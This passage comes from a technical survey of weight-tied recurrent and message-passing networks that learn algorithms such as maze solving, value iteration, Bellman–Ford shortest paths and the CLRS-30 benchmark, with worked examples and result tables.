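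They describe this as the network considering several moves before choosing one. It resembles search as defined earlier, since there are several alternatives and one is chosen. But the network outputs a separate confidence for each of the 64 squares and doesn't pair an origin with a destination, so the viewer partly reconstructs the "candidate moves". Any classifier that starts uncertain and becomes more certain will also spread its confidence over several plausible squares before concentrating it.

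Lookahead would also require the network to represent what happens after a move, such as the opponent's reply. The pictures cannot show a reply or a later position because the readout was trained to mark only the first move. The network's state may have held a great deal of information that the readout was not trained to extract, so the blank early outputs do not show that the network was inactive.

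Preferences for particular moves also rise and fall across the layers of chess networks that do not repeat a block. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reads off the preferred move after each layer of networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. In one puzzle whose solution begins with a knight sacrifice, the earliest readout favours queen moves and captures. Every network the paper examined solved some of the 10,000 test puzzles at a middle layer but got them wrong at the end. Gradual changes of preference and the loss of a correct move are therefore not signs of a repeated search procedure.

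Experiments on the network's state could provide better evidence. Researchers could test whether the state contains the second and third moves of a solution, then alter that information and see whether the first move changes. They could also adapt the maze test in which the goal moves during a run. After the network settles on a sacrifice, they could add a distant defending piece that refutes it on the next move. A network that relies on how the position looks near the sacrifice would tend to keep its answer, while one that takes the reply into account should change it. A single success could still come from a learned pattern that includes the defender, so the test would need many unfamiliar arrangements.

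No published analysis appears to have matched the weight-tied chess networks to a known algorithm, as Knutson and colleagues did for DT-Net. *DART* argues that current recurrent models lack explicit mechanisms for verification, structured exploration and backtracking. This is true of the architecture as designed. Training could still have built similar mechanisms into the parameters, but the results so far give little reason to think it has.

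### Does a higher rating mean more computation?

The easy-to-hard test makes sense for chess only if puzzles with higher ratings need more computation. Schwarzschild and colleagues assumed that they do, but acknowledged that the ratings may be "weak surrogates" for a puzzle's complexity.

The doubt is reasonable because a rating measures how often people fail, and people fail for many reasons. They may overlook a backward bishop move that wins at once, yet easily find a long series of checks because each check leaves only one legal reply. The first puzzle would get the higher rating, even though the second takes more steps to verify. The network is graded on the first move alone, which widens this mismatch between rating and number of steps.

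*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which tested language models on chess puzzles, likewise warns that puzzles easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. Training the models on easy puzzles improved their performance on easy puzzles, but had little effect on puzzles rated above 2,000 or made performance on them slightly worse.

Viakhirev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of difficulty, but only one, the need for more rounds of work, can apply to chess, because the board never grows. One can count those rounds for Sudoku or reachability but not from a chess rating, so it is hard to tell why extra iterations fail to help. The network may not have learned a procedure that it can extend, or the test puzzles may not have needed one.

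A comparison between chess and Sudoku suggests that the choice of task matters a great deal. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) trained transformers with one repeated layer and compared them with ordinary transformers of 15 separate layers. The chess networks were trained on 40,000 puzzles rated below 1,600 and tested on puzzles rated from 1,600 to 2,000. For Sudoku, difficulty was measured by how many times a standard solver had to backtrack. The looped networks ran for 500 iterations at test time. The table gives the best average accuracy for each kind of network.

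| Puzzles | Looped | 15 separate layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, trained difficulty | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Chess, harder | 41.3% | 40.5% |
| Sudoku, trained difficulty | 57.8% | 3.9% |
| Sudoku, harder | 34.7% | 0.2% |

Repeating the layer let networks solve many Sudoku puzzles, and without it they solved almost none. In chess it made no clear difference at either level, although the looped networks had far fewer parameters. Labovich calls chess the least naturally iterative of the study's tasks, which also included prefix sums. The chess result also casts doubt on the 21-point advantage of tied over untied networks in the 2022 experiments. Those untied networks had 124 layers and fitted even their training puzzles less well, so the gap may be largely due to the difficulty of training so many separate layers.

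A measure like the one used for Sudoku could improve the chess test. Stockfish searches positions to increasing depths, so researchers could record the depth at which it settles on the right first move, then compare puzzles with similar ratings but different search depths. If a network needs more iterations to reach a stable answer on the deeper puzzles, its iterations are probably performing some of the lookahead. If the number of iterations is related to neither depth nor rating, the extra iterations are more likely to be refining a judgement based on familiar patterns.

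## Value iteration networks: a Bellman update built into the layers

Finding shortest routes, unlike playing chess, has had a short local rule since the 1950s, and a designer can build it into the repeated block instead of relying on training to find it. The rule compares route lengths, so it should still work when there are loops, which make dead-end filling fail.

The rule comes from a standard way of describing decisions. A problem has *states*, such as the squares of a maze, and in each state an agent chooses an *action*, such as a move up, down, left or right. The action earns a *reward*, which may be zero or negative, and leads to the next state. A *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the largest expected total of discounted rewards the agent can collect from there.

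The Bellman update computes a new value for each state from the current values of the states one action away:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s') \right].$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. In a maze, each move leads to exactly one state, so the sum has only one term. Value iteration repeatedly applies the update to all states at once, and each round of updates is one sweep.

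### A corridor of four squares

Take a corridor A–B–C–G. A step into the goal G earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and the discount is 0.9. The walk ends at G, so the value of G stays at 0. The other values also start at 0.

In the first sweep, moving from C to G is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, while every other move earns no reward and leads to a square that still has value 0. In the second sweep, moving from B to C is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In the third, moving from A to B is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

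| Sweep | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The values spread one square per sweep and then stop changing. A square $d$ steps from the goal gets its final value, $0.9^{d-1}$, in sweep $d$. The agent reaches the goal by taking the action that gave the maximum at each square.

In the looped maze from the earlier section, moving from b to c has a value of 0.9 and moving from b to d has a value of 0.729, so the agent moves to c instead of taking the loop.

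A sweep also brings any two sets of values closer together. If they differ by at most $D$ at every state before the sweep, they differ by at most $\gamma D$ afterwards. Bear and colleagues imposed a condition of this kind on their block. In both cases there is a single fixed point, but the method is weak over long distances. With a discount of 0.9, a square 100 steps from the goal has a value of only about 0.00003.

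### The update as a layer

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noticed that on a grid this update is almost an ordinary convolutional layer. Give each action its own channel, a grid of numbers with one entry per square. For the action "move right", a 3×3 kernel with 0.9 in the middle of its right-hand column and zeros elsewhere copies each square's right-hand neighbour, discounted. Adding the reward gives the worth of moving right from every square. Taking the largest number across the channels then completes the sweep:

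$$Q_a = W^R_a * R + W^V_a * V_n, \qquad V_{n+1} = \max_a Q_a,$$

where $*$ is convolution, $R$ is a map of rewards, and the kernels $W^R_a$ and $W^V_a$ belong to action $a$. The network applies this block $K$ times with the same kernels and feeds in $R$ each time, so it is a weight-tied recurrent network with recall. Its state has just one number per square.

After the last iteration, a final layer turns the numbers $Q_a$ at the agent's own square into a choice of move. The designer fixes the form of the update, the size of the window and the number of iterations. Training sets everything else, including two convolutional layers that turn the picture of the maze into the reward map, the kernels of the repeated block, and the final layer. Tamar and colleagues gave the network examples of the best move but never the correct values or rewards. They used ten channels for eight possible moves,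 and nothing required a channel to represent a real move.

In a real maze, a move into a wall fails, so the outcome of "move right" depends on the square. The design leaves this out because its kernels are the same at every square and in every maze. The trained network compensated through its reward map, which was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. If the penalty for entering a wall exceeds anything the goal can be worth, no route through a wall is ever the best one, so this substitute can work perfectly for a simple maze.

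### Grids with random obstacles

Tamar and colleagues trained their value iteration network on seven shortest routes from each of 5,000 grids with scattered obstacles. They compared it with two networks that had no planning block: a five-layer convolutional network and one whose first layer had a window wide enough to cover the whole map. The table shows the share of new grids on which each network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

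| Grid | Iterations | Value iteration network | Five layers | Wide window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8×8 | 10 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 20 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 36 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest grids, the wide-window network predicted individual moves slightly better than the value iteration network, with 9% wrong against 11%. It still failed on far more routes, so its errors must have come where a wrong move matters. Many of the value iteration network's "errors" were presumably moves along a different but acceptable route.

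Weight tying also helped. When each iteration had its own kernels, success on 16×16 grids fell from 99.3% to 95.6% with the full training set, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it.

These are good results for 2016, but the test was easier than DT-Net's. The test grids were the same size as the training grids, and scattered obstacles leave fairly direct routes. Tamar and colleagues point out that a goal $L$ steps away needs at least $L$ iterations. Thirty-six iterations are enough for most routes across a 28×28 field of obstacles, but a winding corridor in a maze of that size can be several times longer.

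### Longer routes

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Image-to-Image Reasoning Tasks* (Agarwal, Shenoy and Mausam, 2021) tested value iteration networks on perfect mazes with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each square was a picture of a handwritten digit, 1 for a wall and 0 for an open square. The share of mazes with a completely correct path fell from 96.9% at 7×7 to 29.2% at 13×13 and 4.4% at 19×19.

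Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate network for each maze size, so the decline is not a failure to extrapolate. They used only 1,000 mazes per size, a fifth of the number in the 2016 experiments. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) found that value iteration networks trained on only 5 to 40 mazes did not generalize to new ones.

The networks also had too few iterations. Agarwal and colleagues set the number slightly above the width of the maze, so about 20 for a 19×19 maze. Opposite corners of that maze are at least 36 steps apart along rows and columns, and a real route is usually longer. After 20 iterations, even exact value iteration would not have carried the goal's value back to the start, where the network had to choose a move. The 7×7 networks also had too few, about eight iterations for at least 12 steps, yet they nearly always succeeded. In a maze that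 small, a network can probably rely on recognizing cut corners and short dead ends directly.

In one experiment, a much deeper value iteration network performed far worse than a shallower one, even though more iterations should help and can do no harm in exact value iteration. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, trained networks on 25×25 mazes, counting each forward move or turn as one step. With 30 layers, the original design succeeded on 98.8% of routes of up to 60 steps but only 3% of those between 130 and 230. With 300 layers, it succeeded on 0.2% of the short routes and none of the long ones. The deeper network could represent everything the shallower one could, so the problem was in training. Gradients tend to shrink to nothing or grow without limit as they pass back through hundreds of layers.

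Highway VIN, the 2024 design, adds shortcuts that feed results from several depths directly into later layers. During training, some layers follow randomly chosen actions instead of the best one, which spreads the gradient over more squares. A filter then discards any result lower than the ordinary update's. With 300 layers, this network succeeded on 90% of the longest routes. Shortcuts alone did not help, and a 300-layer version with nothing else added failed almost completely.

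### Five thousand layers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, changed the update itself. In their network, DT-VIN, a small convolutional layer reads the maze around each square and produces that square's own transition kernels, so a wall can now block a move instead of carrying a penalty. The layer has $4 \times 3^4 = 324$ weights for four actions, compared with 36 for four shared kernels.

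They also changed the loss. If the shortest route in a training example has $l$ steps, the loss scores the network's answer at regular intervals from layer $l$ onwards. Gradients from easy examples then have fewer layers to cross. Scoring the earlier layers too made the network perform worse than using no extra loss. This makes sense, because it penalizes layers that information about the goal could not yet have reached.

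A third change forces the weights in each kernel to add up to one. Without it, training failed completely. If each layer enlarged its input by 10%, 600 layers would multiply it by about $7 \times 10^{24}$.

The table gives success rates by length of the shortest route. The gated network is a design by Lee and colleagues, described below.

| Network | 35×35, 200–300 steps | 100×100, up to 600 | 100×100, 600–1,200 | 100×100, 1,200–1,800 |
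| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0% | 45.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gated | 0% | 75.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Highway VIN | 54.4% | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DT-VIN | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.6% | 88.7% |

DT-VIN used 600 layers for the smaller mazes and 5,000 for the larger ones. The comparison on the longest routes is somewhat unfair to the gated network, which ran out of memory beyond 600 layers. The highway network did no better at 5,000 layers than at 600, so a lack of layers doesn't explain its weaker results.

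DT-VIN therefore largely solves the problem of long routes, but its training needs the length of the shortest route for every example. It also needs 5,000 layers during training, where DT-Net needed 30 iterations. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, offer a way to ease the second requirement by computing gradients from the fixed point of the Bellman update, as PI-Net does for its learned block. The computation needed for the backward pass then does not grow with the number of sweeps.

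### Breadth-first search as a local rule

A designer can also write the whole rule by hand and leave nothing to training. Cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one local rule, are a natural form for it, and Tsompanas, Dourvas and colleagues (2017), in *Cellular Automata Applications in Shortest Path Problem*, review hand-designed ones. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* expresses breadth-first search as the weights of one repeated convolutional layer. Its kernel is a cross, since moves go only along rows and columns, and each square stores a few numbers with fixed meanings:

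1. A *flood* mark spreads from the start to any open square beside a flooded one. A second flood spreads from the goal.
2. An *age* counter on each square counts the rounds since a flood arrived.
3. Where the two floods meet, a *path* mark appears.
4. A square joins the path if a neighbour is already on it and the square's own age is exactly one greater.

In the four-square corridor with the start at A, the floods reach B and C in the first round and meet in the second. A is one round older than B, and G is one round older than C, so A and G then join the path. The ages serve the same purpose as the values in the Bellman update, since each records a square's distance from where the flood began. Starting from both ends halves the number of rounds before the floods meet. If there are several shortest paths, the rule marks all of them.

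The paper then trained networks of the same general form from scratch on 10,000 grids of 16×16 squares, with random obstacles and routes of about nine steps. On 32×32 grids, the best network with shared weights scored 88.8 and the best with separate weights in each layer scored 81.8, on a scale where a blank answer would score zero.

Training results varied widely between runs, however. Several averages have spreads consistent with some of the five runs scoring about 98 on the training grids and the others scoring zero. If so, six of 20 runs with shared weights learned nothing, compared with three of 20 with separate weights. Sharing weights gave the best result on larger grids but did not make training more reliable.

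The successful networks learned a different rule from the hand-written one. In the paper's example, a network activates every open square, then strengthens the squares between start and goal while gradually fading the rest. The hand-written rule marks squares as part of the path only after the floods have met.

Changing the training grids helped more than copying features of the hand-written rule. The training procedure repeatedly altered grids at random and kept those on which the network did worst. This lengthened the average training route from 9 steps to about 24 and raised the score on 32×32 grids from 90.1 to 97.2. Removing the corners of the kernel, as in the hand-written version, gave similar scores with fewer parameters.

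### What remains when the designer supplies the rule

*Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) has the clearest comparison of a built-in update with a learned one. Its network keeps the repeated convolution but replaces the maximum with an LSTM, the gated update that NeuralSolver also uses. The paper also describes Hyper-VIN, a network that predicts separate kernels for every square and can therefore represent exact value iteration. The table gives the share of starting squares in 15×15 mazes from which each method found a shortest route, using 20 iterations. In the last column, the agent uses a step each time it turns.

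| Method | Moves in four directions | Steps and turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact value iteration | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| Hyper-VIN | 75.1% | 77.6% |
| Value iteration network | 85.8% | 97.8% |
| Gated network | 98.9% | 98.1% |

Even the exact algorithm fails on some squares, because 20 sweeps cover only routes of up to 20 steps. The gated network avoided this limit partly because its 11×11 window carried information five squares per iteration.

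Hyper-VIN can represent exact value iteration, but gradient descent usually found a worse solution, and results varied widely between runs. DT-VIN later got much better results with the same basic idea, so the idea itself was not the problem. How the kernels are produced and kept from growing, and how the loss reaches them, appear to matter as much as the form of the update.

In the last column, the original network outperforms value iteration, the algorithm it imitates, so it cannot have been computing the true values sweep by sweep. Building a layer in the form of a Bellman update therefore does not guarantee that its outputs are values in the intended sense. Lee and colleagues could not explain the network's success. One possible reason is that a turn takes the agent a step but need not take the network an iteration, so information can cross the maze in fewer iterations than the agent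 would need steps.

These averages also overstate how well the gated network handles long routes, because the evaluation uses every open square as a start and most are fairly close to the goal. In the 25×25 mazes of the highway experiments, the gated network succeeded on between 95% and 99% of routes of up to 60 steps, depending on its depth, but on less than 3% of those over 130 steps. A general learned update was easier to train for short routes, but only networks with a Bellman update could handle the long ones, and only after their designers had found a way to train deep versions.

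Some errors remain even when the planning is exact. Agarwal and colleagues also built a hybrid in which a network reads the digits and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard exact method, finds the path. It solved 93.9% of 43×43 mazes. The network read 99.89% of the digits correctly, or all but about two of the 1,849 squares in a maze. Most of these mistakes evidently didn't affect the answer, but a single misread square on the path can make it wrong.

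Neither kind of update has particular difficulty with loops. Lee and colleagues removed walls at random from their training mazes, so many had loops, and the gated network learned to find shortest routes without a built-in maximum. DT-Net's trouble with loops therefore reflects its training on perfect mazes, which have no loops, more than a general limit of learned rules. However, DT-Net did extrapolate to much larger mazes, whereas the value iteration experiments trained a new network for each maze size.

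## Message-passing networks trained on shortest-path algorithms

On a grid, every square has neighbours in the same few directions, so a convolution can carry out a Bellman update. A road map is less regular, because one town may have two roads and another twelve, in no particular order and of different lengths. Such a map is a weighted graph, in which towns are nodes, roads are edges, and each edge has a number called its weight, here the road's length.

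A message-passing network works on a graph of any shape. Each node has a state, which it updates in every round using a summary of the messages from its neighbours. If all rounds use the same parameters, the network is a weight-tied recurrent network. The update rule is local because each node receives messages only from nodes it shares an edge with.

Many message-passing networks are trained on a record of every step a textbook algorithm takes, whereas the maze network DT-Net was trained only on finished paths. Success in the two cases may therefore be evidence of different things.

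### Two updates, term by term

The usual textbook algorithm in this work is Bellman–Ford, which finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, set its update beside that of a message-passing network. For a node $v$, the algorithm computes

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \left( d_u + w_{uv} \right)$$

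and the network computes

$$h_v \leftarrow f_{\text{up}}\left( h_v,\ \min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{agg}}(h_u, w_{uv}) \right).$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. The set also includes $v$ itself, with $w_{vv} = 0$, so that a node can keep its current distance.

| Message-passing network | Bellman–Ford |
| --- | --- |
| State $h_v$, a list of numbers | Distance $d_v$, one number |
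| Message $f_{\text{agg}}(h_u, w_{uv})$ from each neighbour | $d_u + w_{uv}$, the length of the route through that neighbour |
| Aggregator, which combines the messages (here a minimum) | Minimum |
| Update $f_{\text{up}}$ | Keep the minimum as the new distance |

The network's design already supplies the loops over neighbours and rounds, so training only has to find the two small functions. If $f_{\text{agg}}$ learns to add its inputs and $f_{\text{up}}$ learns to pass on the minimum, the network implements the Bellman–Ford algorithm.

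An example graph has five nodes and the edges S–A (weight 4), S–B (1), A–B (2), A–C (1), B–C (5) and C–D (3). The source S starts at distance 0 and the other nodes at infinity.

| Round | S | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | ∞ |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

In round 2, A replaces its direct distance of 4 with the shorter distance through B, $1 + 2 = 3$. C still uses A's old value in that round, so it computes a distance of 5. C corrects this to 4 in round 3, and D makes the matching correction in round 4, after which a fifth round changes nothing.

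Every step in a maze has the same length, so the first number a breadth-first search assigns to a square is correct. With unequal weights, the algorithm may have to revise a node's number several times. After $k$ rounds, each node holds the length of the shortest route that uses at most $k$ edges. A shortest route never needs to visit a node twice, so a graph of $n$ nodes takes at most $n-1$ rounds. This graph needs all four rounds because the best route to D, S–B–A–C–D, has four edges.

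To recover the route, each node also records its predecessor, the neighbour that gave the minimum. D's predecessor is C, C's is A, A's is B and B's is S. Most experiments score these predecessors instead of the distances.

### Why matching the steps should help

In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) prove that for any given graph network, some plain stack of fully connected layers can represent all the same functions. Such a stack could therefore also represent Bellman–Ford, so the graph network's advantage must lie in learning. They propose that a network needs fewer examples when each of its parts has to learn only a simple step of the algorithm, which they call algorithmic alignment.

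Suppose a network has $n$ parts and would give the right answers if those parts computed the functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$. Let $C(f_i)$ be the number of examples that part $i$ needs to learn $f_i$ to within an error $\epsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$. The network aligns with the task at level $M$ if

$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i) \leq M.$$

A small $M$ means good alignment. In a message-passing network, each part learns something like an addition. A single unstructured part would have to learn the whole loop over nodes and rounds, which would take many more examples.

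Their theorem says that $M$ examples are then enough to learn the whole task, with an error and a failure rate at most a constant factor larger than $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. It assumes the following:

1. Small changes to the training inputs change the learned function only slightly.
2. The parts learn one after another, and each receives the correct outputs for its own step.
3. No learned part magnifies differences between its inputs beyond a fixed factor.

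The theorem also assumes that training and test problems come from the same distribution and stay below a fixed size, so it does not predict success on larger graphs. It does not cover learning from answers alone either, because it assumes that each part of the network is trained on the correct result of its own step. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that labels for individual steps are missing in practice, and argue from experiments that the same pattern holds without them.

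Xu and colleagues tested networks on a shortest-path game in which the network must also learn the cost of each move. Networks with four rounds of message passing scored 94% and those with seven scored 95%, although plain Bellman–Ford needs seven rounds. They explain the four-round result by pointing to a faster version of the algorithm. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the four-round network's accuracy by 23 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for a network that could only add up facts about single objects.

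A network can also align with an algorithm that is not a local rule. The graph networks failed to determine whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero, while a network designed to list every subset and evaluate each one scored 98%. That network certainly evaluates alternatives, but its designers built in the enumeration, and it learned only how to evaluate each subset.

Graph networks also match dynamic programming less exactly than the table above suggests. Dynamic programming uses minima and sums, while the layers of a network multiply and add real numbers. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022), Dudzik and Veličković propose a common form for the two, which they call an integral transform. Roughly, both copy values from nodes onto edges, combine them with the edges' own data, and gather the results at the receiving nodes, but they use different operations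 to combine and gather. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that Dudzik and Veličković show that Bellman–Ford and a message-passing network fit this form but do not give a full formal proof.

### Copying every round

Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, trained networks to reproduce an algorithm's intermediate steps as well as its result. They ran Bellman–Ford on 20-node graphs and recorded every node's distance and predecessor after each round. The network had to produce the same values in each round and signal when the algorithm had finished, and the loss counted errors in every round. This is step supervision, and researchers call the recorded values hints. The same network also learned breadth-first search, marking in each round which nodes the source could reach.

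The training set had 100 graphs from each of seven families, including grids, trees and random graphs. The table gives the share of nodes whose final predecessor was right.

| Network | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% |
| Mean | 93.2% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Sum | 80.5% | 52.1% | 37.3% |
| Maximum, without breadth-first search | 78.3% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
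| Maximum, final answers only | 95.6% | 85.9% | 78.8% |

The choice of aggregator mattered most. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a sum can keep everything about the collection of messages, a mean loses how many there were, and a maximum loses all but the largest. The maximum's loss is harmless for Bellman–Ford, which needs only the smallest value, because a network can get a minimum from a maximum by reversing the signs of the messages. In round 3 of the example, C compares 5 (its own value), 4 (through A) and 6 (through B), and keeps the 4. If C had three more neighbours offering routes of length 10, the minimum would still be 4, but the sum would rise from 15 to 45 and the mean from 5 to 7.5.

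Larger graphs often have nodes with more neighbours, so networks that sum or average incoming messages have to process values that did not occur in training. On graphs with 100 nodes, the summing network's predicted distances grew to infinity.

Step supervision had a less consistent effect. The full training method beat training only on final answers by ten points at 100 nodes. But a network trained to copy Bellman–Ford without also learning breadth-first search did worse at 20 and 50 nodes than one trained only on final answers. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning breadth-first search, the easier algorithm, at the same time.

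On graphs of 1,500 nodes, 75 times larger than those in training, the best network still got 67.7% of the predecessors right. This is real extrapolation, but one wrong predecessor can make a whole route wrong. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 88.8% per node would give a ten-edge route only a 30% chance of being completely right.

The learned rule also depended on the kind of graph used in training. A network trained only on random graphs found 63% of the final predecessors in trees of 100 nodes, while one trained on trees found 97%. Bellman–Ford works equally well on both kinds of graph. So a network trained to copy every step of the algorithm can still learn a version of the rule that relies on local features of its training graphs.

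Veličković and colleagues found a different mismatch with Prim's algorithm, which adds one node at a time to connect all the nodes with the lowest total edge weight. The network that combined messages by taking their maximum often reached the algorithm's result without following its order. On graphs of 100 nodes, it chose the right next node only 41% of the time, yet 90% of its final connections were right.

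### Thirty textbook algorithms

In 2022, a team led by Veličković turned this kind of test into a benchmark, CLRS-30, named after the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, which is known as CLRS from its authors' initials. It covers 30 of the book's algorithms, including ones for sorting, matching strings and finding paths in graphs. Networks train on problems with at most 16 items and are tested on problems with 64. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) describes this size gap as a key feature of the design. The score is the share of correct pointers or labels, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

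*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) compares its network with older ones. The table shows two of the older networks, both trained with hints, and some of the algorithms on which the networks' results differ. G-ForgetNet's design uses the fact that each intermediate state of these algorithms determines the next. For most algorithms, FloydNet's figures are from the better of its runs with and without hints.

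| Algorithm | Triplet-GMPNN (2022) | G-ForgetNet (2024) | FloydNet (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bellman–Ford | 97.4% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Floyd–Warshall (distances between all pairs) | 48.5% | 56.3% | 96.2% |
| Strongly connected components | 43.4% | 53.5% | 90.1% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching | 19.5% | 12.5% | 99.4% |
| Quickselect (finding an item by rank) | 0.5% | 6.3% | 80.3% |
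| Optimal binary search tree | 73.8% | 83.6% | 82.9% |
| Average of all thirty | 80.0% | 82.9% | 96.6% |

The older networks already did well on Bellman–Ford, so most of the later progress came on other algorithms. The best average is now slightly higher than FloydNet's. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports averages of 97.0% with a separate network for each task and 97.2% with one network for all thirty, both without hints.

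These scores are not evidence about local rules, because both leading designs gave up local message passing. They store a state for every pair of items $(i, k)$ and update it through every third item $j$, by combining the states of $(i, j)$ and $(j, k)$. The model for this is the Floyd–Warshall update,

$$D_{ik} \leftarrow \min\left(D_{ik},\ D_{ij} + D_{jk}\right).$$

Joining two known routes can double the number of edges covered, so $L$ rounds can be enough for routes of $2^L$ edges, whereas $L$ rounds of Bellman–Ford cover only $L$ edges. But the work per round grows with the cube of the number of items, and 64 items require 262,144 combinations.

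FloydNet is not weight-tied either. Its parameter count grows from 20 million at 8 layers to 144 million at 64, so each layer evidently has its own parameters. Mohsenvand's network does repeat one block, with about 147,000 parameters.

Some algorithms remain difficult. FloydNet's lowest scores are on quickselect, the optimal search tree and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum (86.2%). Mohsenvand's separate networks scored 73.0% on depth-first search, which follows one branch of a graph as far as it goes before backing up, and 89.0% on a scheduling task. The optimal search tree needs a short recurrence over intervals, which Mohsenvand says gradient descent does not find from answers alone. A program that listed every formula in a small grammar found it from 200 examples, though the grammar's design relied on knowing the answer.

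The training data caused much of the difficulty with strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Small graphs rarely contain a component that edges enter at several different nodes. Adding graphs on which trained copies of the network disagreed to the training set raised accuracy from 90.0% to 97.1% in a version of the network that passes on only yes-or-no values.

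### Taking the steps away

Training on the step-by-step record, known as hints, does not always help. Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet with and without hints and found that hints raised accuracy on six algorithms, with the largest gain on depth-first search, from 75% to 100%. But hints lowered accuracy from 94% to 25% on binary search and from 96% to 64% on Floyd–Warshall. The comparison is biased towards training without hints, because memory limits restricted the networks with hints to 8 layers while the others had 32 to 80. It also seems plausible that copying the order of steps in a textbook algorithm holds back a parallel network. The textbook version of Floyd–Warshall admits one new intermediate node at a time, whereas FloydNet can consider all of them at once.

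CLRS-30 also tests long routes less than its graph sizes suggest. On its 64-node graphs, the longest routes in the Bellman–Ford answers have only 4 to 7 edges. Mohsenvand therefore ran trained Bellman–Ford networks on a map of 250 towns, where the farthest town was 63 roads from the source. In the training graphs, that distance could be at most 15.

After 71 rounds, three copies of the general network, trained only on answers, predicted the correct predecessor for 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns. They made no mistakes within 26 roads of the source, so they had extrapolated to some extent. But more rounds did not extend the correct predictions farther from the source. The copies scored best after 2, 3 and 19 rounds and then got worse, much like the overthinking in the early prefix-sum networks.

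These networks carry real-valued states from round to round, so small errors can build up. If a mark that should stay at 1 shrinks by 3% per round, it falls to 0.22 after 50 rounds. Restricting each state to a few exact values prevents this, because every round can restore the mark to 1.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova took this approach in 2025 with a network called DNAR. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes DNAR as giving nodes discrete states and separating their updates from arithmetic on continuous numbers. Because there are finitely many states, researchers can check every possible transition to establish that the network is correct on graphs of any size. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) reports that DNAR solved several CLRS-30 problems with 100% accuracy. However, it was trained with teacher forcing, which feeds in the correct state at every step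 regardless of what the network produced. Without hints, according to Mohsenvand, its breadth-first search labelled only 79% of nodes correctly at 64 nodes.

Mohsenvand's alternative design, the cold block, learns its discrete states without hints. It rebuilds its state every round from the input and a set of yes-or-no values, so no rounding errors carry over. On the 250-town map it named every predecessor correctly in all three copies, starting at round 63, and its state stopped changing after 71 or 72 rounds. But this network did not learn to add up routes. Its designer built in the rule

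$$R(u,v) \leftarrow \min\left(R(u,v),\ \min_k \left[R(u,k) + W(k,v)\right]\right),$$

where $R$ holds the best route lengths so far, $W$ holds the weights of single edges, and $k$ runs over intermediate nodes that pass learned tests. This is essentially the Bellman–Ford update with a learned filter, and Mohsenvand counts such results as a ceiling rather than as something learned.

Depth-first search is better evidence for learning from answers, because the cold block has no built-in route sums for that task. The block trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes with 8 to 32 rounds, then solved every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes when it ran for as many rounds as there were nodes. The general network's accuracy on the same task had varied widely between copies.

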